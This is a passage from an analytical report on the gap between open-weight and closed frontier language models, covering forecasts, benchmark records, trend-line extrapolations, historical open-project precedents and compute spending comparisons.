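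Sernau set no date for open models to "eclipse" OpenAI, so nobody can say that prediction was wrong, but he was wrong about how open models would advance. The best open-weight models of 2026 come from companies that train very large models from scratch, and Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter models that impressed him. His point about secrecy has held up much better, as the outcome of the opposite forecast shows.

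In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that from the following year "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025). He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial rivals, and pointed out that Llama had gone in one year from matching an older generation of models to competing with the best. Llama 3.1 405B had just come within a fraction of a point of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, so the forecast required only a little more progress of the same kind.

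No Llama model took the lead. SemiAnalysis writes that Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, "squashed" the optimism that DeepSeek-R1 had created three months earlier. By July 2025, a Meta spokesperson was telling reporters that the company expected to train both open and closed models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even as Zuckerberg published another essay in favour of open source. His forecast also failed for open models in general, but much less badly than it did for Llama, as Chinese companies took Meta's place a few months behind the frontier.

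In August 2026, SemiAnalysis made the more careful claim that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each successive era of language models, a pattern it calls "remarkably consistent". It describes three eras, each beginning when a closed lab finds something new and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what the lab did and copy it, closing the gap until the next discovery opens a new one. For each era, SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to match the closed model that started it.

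The table compares its results with the average time between releases by the leading closed labs. The first catch-up time starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Days between closed releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
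| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

Three eras give only two halvings, and the second depends on the choice of closed model. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests. Against GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell only about 30%, from 8.5 months to 6. The first halving is open to a similar objection, because by SemiAnalysis' own account DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release, in the era when catching up supposedly took 17 months.

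The last column shows that open models have stayed two to four closed releases behind throughout, so the catch-up time may have shrunk mainly because closed labs now release models more often. This isn't conclusive, since a release in 2026 may be a smaller step than one in 2023.

SemiAnalysis considers the objection that closed labs now spend longer on safety testing, which gives competitors a head start. It replies that such delays are not new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, while Anthropic held Claude Mythos for perhaps 114 days before the release of Fable. SemiAnalysis also says that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on its combined score, but that its own staff still prefer Fable for daily work. It adds that the future it projects is less bad for closed labs than readers might think.

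Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, told NDTV in July 2026 for *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that "soon there won't be a gap at all," because what had taken ten months now took four. The article is about AISI's estimates of the gap on cyber tasks, which fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. If he meant those figures, he compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5.

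The same month, Mozilla announced that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and put the performance gap at 3%. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and according to Tom's Hardware, its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. In September, the next version of the report put open models more than four months behind.

### Forecasts that the closed labs would pull away

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on how AI would develop over the rest of the decade. He granted that open models were "pretty good" at the time but thought this would change dramatically within a couple of years. He argued that almost all progress in training methods was happening inside the leading labs, which had stopped publishing it, so he expected "far more divergence ahead," including between closed and open models.

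The two years in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in mid-2026, and the lag had not grown. In 2025 *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* … already said the forecast was "not holding up well". *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* calls it his one clear miss. Labs did keep their methods secret, as he expected, but secrecy kept them only months ahead.

OpenAI's o1 models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI did not publish how it had trained them. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* describes the ability as "surprisingly easy" to reproduce, and says that everyone copied it within a few months. He gives the example of DeepScaleR, a model with fewer than two billion parameters. About $4,500 of extra training made it competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics, though he found it "hilariously awful" at everything else.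 Copying one narrow skill doesn't amount to catching up with the frontier, but it does make it hard for a lab to keep a method to itself.

The *Scorecard* argues that if Chinese developers merely distilled American models, as some defenders of Aschenbrenner's forecast say, the forecast looks worse. His case for locking down the labs assumed that protecting their secrets and weights could secure a lasting lead, but a competitor that can copy a model from its answers doesn't need to steal either. This reasoning seems right, though it holds only while the labs sell access to their best models. The *Scorecard* also credits DeepSeek with real advances in model design.

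Nathan Lambert, who works on the fully open Olmo models at AI2, wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that by far the most likely future was a continuing lag of six to nine months, though he would like to be wrong. Every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller, and he thought the talk overblown each time. He believed open models would win only if somebody invented something fundamental, such as a way to merge separately trained expert models or to cut the cost of training a hundredfold.

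By May he had become more pessimistic. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he wrote that he expected American closed labs "to clearly draw ahead". He added that he was surprised they had not already done so, given how much more computing power they had for training and research.

Lambert's main reason is that developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The best tasks are the ones people bring to products like Claude Code, and the closed labs have far more of those users. Lambert still expects open models to keep pace on established benchmarks, because their developers have plenty of talent and enough computing power for that. But he expects them to fall behind at helping someone who keeps bringing new problems.

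The two essays are in some tension. In February, Lambert expected open models to stay close in only one field, coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. In May, he named work with coding agents as the first area the closed labs could dominate. Both forecasts can be true if open models do well on programming tests but worse when helping a working programmer, as SemiAnalysis' staff reported about Kimi K3.

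Developments since May have not settled the matter. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then K3.1 Pro, and each trailed the frontier at release by less than Lambert's six to nine months. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 came near the best closed models on popular benchmarks and fell far behind in cyber work and mathematics, which is roughly the pattern Lambert described. He also expects Chinese developers to be the first to have trouble with funding, but the effects would not appear in their models until 2027.

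One report supports his view for a different reason. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, November 2026) says that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. This claim deserves little weight until a better source confirms it. If it proves true, the lag will grow with every closed release during those delays.

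Bettors on Manifold also seem to expect a long lag. In April 2026, a market closing in 2030 on whether open AI will remain at least a year behind stood at 75%. That price is hard to reconcile with the measurements, none of which showed the best open models a year behind in 2026. The traders may expect the gap to widen, or they may expect whoever settles the market to accept its disputed premise. Manifold showed only 16 traders, all using play money, so the price is weak evidence of informed opinion.

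### Two lines that reach zero

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the most precise forecast of parity. Open models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024, and he extended the trend until it reached zero around 3 December 2026. He joked that readers should liquidate their pensions, but he did not believe the forecast, noting that the average lag across his 18 separate measures had stayed flat at about five months.

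On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Raschka used a different index from Dborin, and the line was more accurate on Dborin's. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so high relative to the frontier before.

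Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On those scores, K3.1 Pro was 31 days behind when Moonshot launched it and 43 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag would then have been 72 days. The line's forecast was therefore two to three months too short on either index. The flat average of five months describes typical performance on individual tests, so it isn't directly comparable, but as a guess at the overall lag it would have been too long by about the same amount.

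Mozilla's figures imply a second crossing date. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's fit put open models 4.4 months behind, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. The date below is calculated from those three numbers and is not a forecast that Tom's Hardware attributes to Mozilla.

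1. In 4.4 months closed models go through 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.80 doublings. That is their lead, and it means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.
2. Each month open models gain 1 ÷ 3.9 = 0.256 doublings and closed models gain 1 ÷ 5.5 = 0.182, so the lead shrinks by 0.075 doublings a month.
3. At that rate the lead disappears in 0.80 ÷ 0.075 = 10.7 months.

Mozilla's data ran to 1 September 2026, so open models would catch up in late July 2027. In this forecast, too, the lag falls in a straight line to zero, by about 0.41 months every month, even though the capabilities of both open and closed models grow exponentially.

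The crossing date depends heavily on the two growth rates. If closed models' task lengths doubled every 4.2 months instead of 5.5, the crossing would be almost five years away. If they doubled every 3.9 months, the same as open models', open models would never catch up. A small error in either rate could change the date this much, and few open models have task lengths long enough to help estimate the open-model rate precisely.

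### Why such lines mislead

Open models reduce their lag mostly by imitation. A follower has to learn that something is possible, work out how to do it, train a model and publish the weights. It can get faster at every step without the total time reaching zero, and it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Dborin's straight line has no such limit. If it described a real process, open models would have taken the lead in December and moved further ahead every month after that.

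In an invented example, copying always takes at least two months. The lag starts at ten months, and the part above two months halves every eight months, so the lag is six months after eight months and four after sixteen. A straight line through those three points fits well and reaches zero after about 26 months. The true lag would then still be nearly three months, and it would fall by less than one more month after that.

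Something similar may explain why open models double faster in Mozilla's fit. Developers can progress more quickly when someone else has already found what works. Once open models caught up, their developers would have to find the next step themselves, and the data doesn't show how fast they would do that.

The lag drops suddenly with each new leading open model, so a trend line drawn just after a strong release suggests that open models will soon overtake closed ones. Mozilla captions one of its charts "the gap resets every release cycle". *How far behind is open-source AI?* records the widest lag in December 2024. A trend line ending there would have appeared to confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction, made half a year earlier, that the gap would widen, but DeepSeek-R1 came out less than four weeks later.

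Choosing a different first or last model can move the crossing date by decades. Each line below joins only two releases, so it is cruder than a proper fit, but the lags come from published counts.

| Index | First model and lag | Last model and lag | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | DeepSeek-V3, 9.8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2.2 months | September 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | DeepSeek-V3, 9.8 months | GLM-5.2, 3.4 months | March 2027 |
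| Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1, 130 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days | Mid-2028 |
| Progress Index | Llama 3.1 405B, 71 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days | About 2047 |

The first two lines start from the same model and end about two months apart, but their crossings differ by half a year. The bottom line is nearly flat because Llama 3.1 405B was already only 71 days behind in July 2024. Someone who starts there will conclude that open models have barely reduced their lag in over two years.

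Changing the tests can also change the measured gap. On 17 July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Fable 5. In September Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the index with different tests, and K3 scored 44, nine points behind Fable 5.1. Some of the wider gap comes from the newer closed model, but K3 itself had not changed. The same may have happened with K3.1 Pro. Willison gave its score as 55 in October, and EconoTimes gave it as 46 to 47 in December, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. EconoTimes doesn't say which version of the index or which settings it used, so those two scores don't show that the gap grew.

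*How far behind is open-source AI?* rescores old models on new tests, which avoids that break but makes the early years unreliable. Today's tests are so hard that models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where their order is partly due to chance. The page leaves out one small model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above rivals that were clearly stronger at the time. Noise in the early lags also makes the slope of any trend line that starts with them unreliable.

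The apparent trend also depends on which index is used. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the 2026 lag slightly above the roughly three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI changed its method in between, so the difference is poor evidence that the lag is growing. The figures also give little sign that it has shrunk sharply.

### The case for taking the trend seriously

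The evidence still suggests that the lag has shrunk. AISI's estimates of the lag on cyber tasks fell within a year, and AISI had no stake in that result. The catch-up times in SemiAnalysis' table also fell, even with the less favourable choice of closed model. The private tests that put open models eight to ten months behind give reason to doubt the shortest estimates, but they don't show that the lag used to be shorter.

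Aschenbrenner and Lambert both had good reasons to expect the closed labs to pull away, since the labs had more hardware, money and users, as well as secret methods. The labs kept these advantages throughout 2025, but open models did not fall further behind. Lambert wonders whether this is because performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so that a large advantage in hardware produces a fairly small one in results. Whatever the reason, two years of forecasts of a widening gap have failed, which should somewhat reduce confidence in the theory behind them.

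The minimum time for copying can also change. Lambert points out that Chinese labs build openly on one another's innovations, which spreads new techniques faster than private conversations do in Silicon Valley. He thinks China is the most likely place for a discovery that would change who leads. If the copying time fell from three months to one, open models would still be behind, but most customers would hardly notice.

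Open models also catch up when progress at the frontier pauses. According to SemiAnalysis, closed models improved little on GPT-4 for most of the first era, because OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. That gave DeepSeek-V3 time to match GPT-4o. Lambert rejects the popular prediction that all models will eventually reach the same limit, and the 2026 scores show no sign of one, but a pause of a few months would be enough for open models to catch up temporarily.

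An open-weight model could therefore take first place for a while even if no trend line for the gap reached zero. This came close to happening in October 2026. If Anthropic had waited until mid-November to release its late-September models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had the highest score on the Intelligence Index when its weights came out.

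## How often open projects have caught closed ones

Trend lines are a poor guide to when an open-weight model will take first place, so this section looks at past cases. Since March 2023, no open-weight language model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Open projects in chess, Go, biology and operating systems have done much better, though most had an easier task.

### Twenty records, all closed

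A model sets a record on the ECI if it scores higher than every model released before it. In Epoch AI's table of dated scores, which runs to early August 2026, 18 models set a record, from GPT-4 at 126.2 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. All 18 are closed. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. The count includes only one model when OpenAI released two on the same day that both beat the old record, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Including both brings the total to 23.

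Epoch AI's own count through June also came to 18 leaders, including GPT-4 and the 17 that followed it. The two lists can't be identical, because GPT-5.5 Pro still led in Epoch AI's count and Fable 5 had passed it by August. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, so a model that narrowly held the record can later lose its place in the list. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex in the May 2026 scores and would have held the record for two weeks, but it was behind in the August scores.

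GPT-6 Astra took the record in September 2026. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, now puts the highest score at 174, more than 11 points above Fable 5. The strongest open-weight model of the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed model on both of Artificial Analysis' indexes, so it is unlikely to have led Epoch AI's. By December 2026 there had been about 20 records, or about 25 if same-day releases count separately.

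Some open-weight models came close. The table compares six of them with the record on the day each launched, using Epoch AI's August scores.

| Open-weight model | Launch | Score | Record at the time | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 |
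| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

The 90% interval around Llama's score included the record, and the interval around Qwen3's only just did. The later shortfalls are larger partly because the same lag means a larger gap in points when the frontier moves faster. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

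Open developers have never been ahead of the current leader, but they have matched almost every past one. Kimi K3 outscores 15 of the 18 record-setting models, all except GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

### From 20 failures to a forecast

The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance of success on the next try after a run of failures. Here it assumes that every record has the same unknown chance of going to an open-weight model, and that before any evidence, all values of that chance between 0 and 100% are equally likely.

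After *n* failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. With 20 failures that is 1/22, or 4.5%, so the next record has a 21/22 chance of being closed. If it is closed, there are now 21 failures, and the record after it has a 22/23 chance of being closed too. The chance that all of the next ten are closed is the product of ten such fractions:

21/22 × 22/23 × … × 30/31 = 21/31

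Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 21/31. The chance that at least one of the ten is open is therefore 10/31, or 32%. With 25 failures it would be 10/36, or 28%, so the exact count makes little difference. Epoch AI found that leaders since GPT-4 have typically held first place for about seven weeks. At that pace, ten records would take 16 months, ending around April 2028.

The starting assumption matters much more than the count. With no failures, the same rule gives a 91% chance that an open model takes at least one of the first ten records, which few people would have accepted in 2023. Another standard starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100%, and with 20 failures it produces 18% instead of 32%.

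How we count a single disputed case would change the result even more. Epoch AI once treated Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that tie counts as a success, Laplace's rule gives 53%.

The rule also treats the 20 records as independent contests, but they were not, because labs often beat only their own records. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro and gained 0.3 points. The record has passed from one lab to another 12 times by Globaia's count, which makes 13 periods of leadership. Open developers led none of them, so the rule gives them a 42% chance of leading at least once in the next ten changes of lab. At the past rate, those changes would take about three years.

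Some closed developers have also failed to take the lead. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the model fell 0.6 points short of the record in July 2025. Meta's closed Muse Spark did not lead either. Epoch AI also found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. Because the best open-weight models now come mostly from China, the count can't separate the effect of releasing weights from the effect of being a Chinese company with less hardware.

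It also reflects what the leading companies chose to release. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.7. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which scores 150.0, but kept that model's weights private. Publishing them would have set a record for open models.

A count that began earlier would include some open successes. Epoch AI's public index doesn't score models from before 2023, but Google published the weights of its language models BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019, when each was among the best in the world. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. The leading developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models in 2020, beginning with GPT-3. Open models were therefore at the frontier while the richest developers were releasing them, but the 20 failures come from after that practice ended.

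### Chess and Go

In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Training took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine, and won 28 without losing any. DeepMind published the method but never released the program.

Within weeks, Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started Leela Chess Zero to rebuild AlphaZero. Volunteers downloaded the latest network, had it play itself on their graphics cards and uploaded the games. A central server trained the network on those games and sent out the improved version. The games didn't depend on one another, so a slow or unreliable home connection did little harm.

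In May 2019, 17 months after DeepMind's paper, Leela beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Nobody could test Leela against AlphaZero directly, so it had caught up only in the sense that it beat a newer version of the engine AlphaZero had beaten. DeepMind had by then moved on to other problems, so Leela was trying to match a program that was no longer improving.

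Something similar happened in Go. Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero in October 2017, days after DeepMind published the method behind its Go program AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that repeating the training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, and he asked volunteers to share the work.

KataGo, which David Wu described in 2019, surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips. ELF OpenGo had used thousands of chips for two weeks. Wu attributed a roughly fiftyfold reduction in computation to improvements in the method. KataGo didn't use volunteers' computers until later, so its early success is evidence of the value of better methods, not of pooled compute.

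The open-source chess engine Stockfish is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because it overtook commercial engines that were still improving. In 2013 Linscott built Fishtest, a system that tests each proposed change to Stockfish by playing thousands of games on volunteers' machines. Stockfish won the engine championship the next year, beating the commercial engine Komodo in the final. But most of the commercial engines had only one or two programmers each, so Stockfish probably had more people and computing power than its closed rivals, whereas open language-model developers have less of both than the closed labs.

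### Proteins, pictures and operating systems

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is closer to modern AI development because copying it took research as well as hardware. DeepMind showed its results at a competition in late 2020, months before it published the full method. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

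RoseTTAFold, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, appeared in mid-2021 and was somewhat less accurate than DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. In 2022 OpenFold, another academic project, used DeepMind's published paper and code to train a model from scratch that was about as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Both groups could use the same public archive of protein structures as DeepMind. Open developers of language models lack access to the private conversations and coding sessions that closed labs learn from.

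Open projects caught up fastest in image generation. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stable Diffusion's weights came out four and a half months later, in August. The start-up Stability AI paid for the roughly 150,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours used to train the first version. Stable Diffusion caught up in the sense that many people found its pictures comparable and could make them on a home computer, which is a looser standard than a benchmark record.

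Closed companies then improved their generators. Several creators of Stable Diffusion, which had been the leading open model, founded Black Forest Labs, which introduced its FLUX.1 models in August 2024. The company published the weights of two versions but sold the strongest, which could compete with the best generators, only as a service.

Linux took much longer to catch up. Linus Torvalds announced it in August 1991 as a free operating system that would behave like Unix, which several companies sold in partly incompatible versions. A published standard, POSIX, already described much of what a Unix system had to do. Volunteers could write separate parts, such as a printer driver, without waiting for one another. By November 2017, all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers ran Linux.

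Rich companies did much of the work on Linux. In 2000, IBM said it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. IBM made its money from hardware and services, so it gained from a free system that ran on its machines. Unix vendors eventually cut their own spending. Linux is therefore better evidence of what companies can do with shared software than of what volunteers can do alone.

These examples are famous because they succeeded, so counting them does not give a success rate. YaCy, a search engine that has run on volunteers' computers since 2003, never came close to rivaling Google. The image editor GIMP is almost as old as Linux and has not displaced Photoshop among professionals. A fair sample would include many more projects that fell short, some of them now forgotten.

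### What the successes had in common

The table sets today's language models beside the main precedents. The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Case | Time to catch up | Published method | Fixed target | Work in independent pieces | Leader stopped investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 17 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 copies | 7 months for a near match | Partly | Yes | No | No |
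| Stable Diffusion | 4.5 months | Yes | Briefly | No | No |
| Linux | More than 20 years | Yes, for the interface | Mostly | Yes | Eventually |
| Open-weight language models | Not yet | Partly | No | Mostly no | No |

The fixed target looks like the most important condition. Every success in the table matched something that didn't change for a while, and open-weight language models have likewise matched 15 of the 18 record-setters. To lead, an open developer has to beat whatever model is best on the day it releases its own. If it starts a three-month training run to beat today's leader, one or two newer models will probably be ahead by the time it finishes, because a leader typically stays on top for seven weeks.

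When no new model takes the lead for a while, open models can catch up only if they are already close behind. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but the best open-weight model from that period in Epoch AI's table, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 118.0, eight points below GPT-4. Open developers were too far behind to catch up even in that time. They might need much less time now, but no model since GPT-4 has led for longer than o1's 98 days.

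The leading labs have not stopped investing either. Epoch AI describes the American data-centre programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. DeepMind could leave chess once it had shown what its system could do, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn revenue from the models that open developers want to overtake. A shortage of money is the most likely reason they would stop investing, and it would probably hurt open developers as well.

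Language-model training is also much harder to split up than self-play. Volunteers' computers could play thousands of chess games between updates to the network, but the chips that train a language model normally share their results after every batch. The condition about methods is the only one even partly met, because the closed labs' secrets have usually lasted only a few months.

### Why this time could be different

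The best argument for open models is that they no longer depend on volunteers. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai train on large clusters of chips, so their work doesn't have to split into independent pieces. They can also pay researchers to work out unpublished methods. Leela's contributors had neither advantage. If one of these companies had as much hardware as OpenAI, the record of volunteer projects would have little bearing on its chances of catching up.

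Firms also change their policies on releasing weights, sometimes quickly. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek-R1's success as one reason. If one of the three labs that have held the record released the weights of its best model, an open-weight model could take the lead immediately, without open projects having caught up.

Changes in the other direction are at least as likely. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, as Meta did the same month. Companies that are behind can use free weights to win users. Once they lead, they have a stronger reason to sell access, as Black Forest Labs did. An open developer could therefore build the best model and decide not to release its weights, which would leave the count of open records at zero.

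### How far to move the estimate

The record since 2023 deserves the most weight because it concerns the same technology and mostly the same companies. Laplace's rule gives a 28% to 32% chance that an open model will set at least one of the next ten records, and the Jeffreys version gives 18%. Many of the failures overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate failures would be. But the higher figures rest on a starting assumption that favors open models. About one in four is a reasonable working estimate for the period to April 2028.

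The chess and Go projects should barely change that figure. Volunteers rebuilt a published method using work that splits easily, which is little evidence that a pool can overtake a lab that keeps improving. AlphaFold 2 and the image generators make it more likely that open developers will match any particular closed model within months, but the language-model data already shows this. Linux is better evidence for parity over decades, if progress slows and the closed companies lose interest, than for parity in the next two years.

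Funding for open-weight models could raise the estimate by several percentage points, and the temptation to close a winning model could lower it by about as much. If an open-weight model takes the record, its lead will probably be small and brief. In four of the 17 changes of leader between GPT-4 and Fable 5, the new leader was ahead by less than one point, and the typical leader held first place for seven weeks. A record like that would make the parity claim true for a few weeks, but it would not make open models "unbeatable" in LeCun's sense.

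## Whether developers with a tenth of the compute can keep up

Most developers of open-weight models have far less hardware than the closed labs, and many forecasters expect this to keep them behind. Their argument goes as follows:

1. More compute makes better models.
2. Developers of open models have about a tenth as much compute as the closed labs.
3. Using compute more efficiently can't make up for a tenfold shortfall.
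4. Open models will therefore stay behind.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI defends a cautious version of this argument in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). He accepts that more compute doesn't always win, and thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. But few people dispute that it usually does. The main disagreements are over how large the shortfall is and how much of it a clever developer can recover.

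### The size of the shortfall

The tenfold figure comes from comparing Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. Epoch AI chose these companies because it could find data on their spending. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* charts the results. However, the three companies' figures cover different parts of the year, as Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026) notes.

| Company | Months of 2025 covered | Research and training compute | Compute for serving users | Total |
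|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | 9 | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Z.ai | 6 | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.19 billion |

Based on the unadjusted figures, Anthropic spent 18 times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Scaling the two smaller companies' spending up to a full year brings their total to about $0.62 billion and lowers the ratio to 11. The ratio would be slightly lower still if their spending rose during the year.

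Each company on its own was much further behind. On the same full-year basis, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. On research and training alone, it spent 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. The research and training figures are the fairer comparison here, because other companies can pay to serve an open-weight model to users.

OpenAI's lead was larger still. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, or 27 times what MiniMax and Z.ai spent combined. Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that it is quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

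Comparable figures are missing for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make many of the strongest open-weight models. Some indirect evidence suggests that Moonshot is short of hardware. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the company stopped accepting new users a few days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. But this shows a shortage of chips for serving customers, and Moonshot may have had plenty for training.

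The computing power of the American companies that release open weights is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates chip use for five labs, including Meta's, which it thinks was probably not the best equipped in 2025. Nvidia and Amazon aren't among the five. Nvidia designs the chips and Amazon rents them out, so both could presumably use many, but that doesn't show how many they devote to open models. The tenfold shortfall is therefore well supported for two companies but only a guess for the developers closest to the frontier.

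### Experiments and final training runs

A lab's compute budget is much larger than the compute used to train the model it releases. Before the final run, researchers train many smaller models to learn which data, designs and settings work, and they discard most of what they try. Epoch AI found that final runs take a small fraction of research compute. At MiniMax the share was about 12%, excluding its video models, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share was similar.

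Two labs could use the same amount of compute on their final training runs even if one had far more overall. Suppose a rich lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 12 for the final run and 88 for experiments. A poor lab with 10 units that divides them the same way has only 1.2 for its final run. If it already knew exactly what to do, it could use 9 units for that run and come close to the rich lab's 12.

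How much of the shortfall matters therefore depends on how much compute a developer needs to find out what works. Ho considers three ways to get more from limited compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps developers with less compute more than those with more, because a tenfold shortfall is still tenfold if everyone becomes twice as efficient.

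### Inventing better methods

Of the three, only inventing new methods could put a developer with less compute in the lead. Such a developer has some reason to try risky ideas, because a failed small training run wastes less money than a failed huge one. Rich labs may therefore prefer methods they already trust.

DeepSeek has produced at least two important methods. MLA compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another, which removes the need for a second model to evaluate them.

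But testing ideas takes compute, and a lab with more compute can test more of them. Checking whether an idea that works in a small model will still work in a large one also takes bigger experiments. Ho adds that some inventions save more compute the larger the model is. His example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helped the developers with the most compute more than anyone else.

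The rich labs can also pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after he adjusts for the lower cost of living in China. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. He grants that someone with less compute might have made the same discoveries, but nobody did.

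Open developers also lose the possible advantage of inventing better methods when they publish them. Once DeepSeek describes a method, OpenAI can use it on ten times as many chips. New methods probably help the closed labs more overall, although a single lucky discovery could still put an open model ahead for a while.

### Copying the leaders' methods

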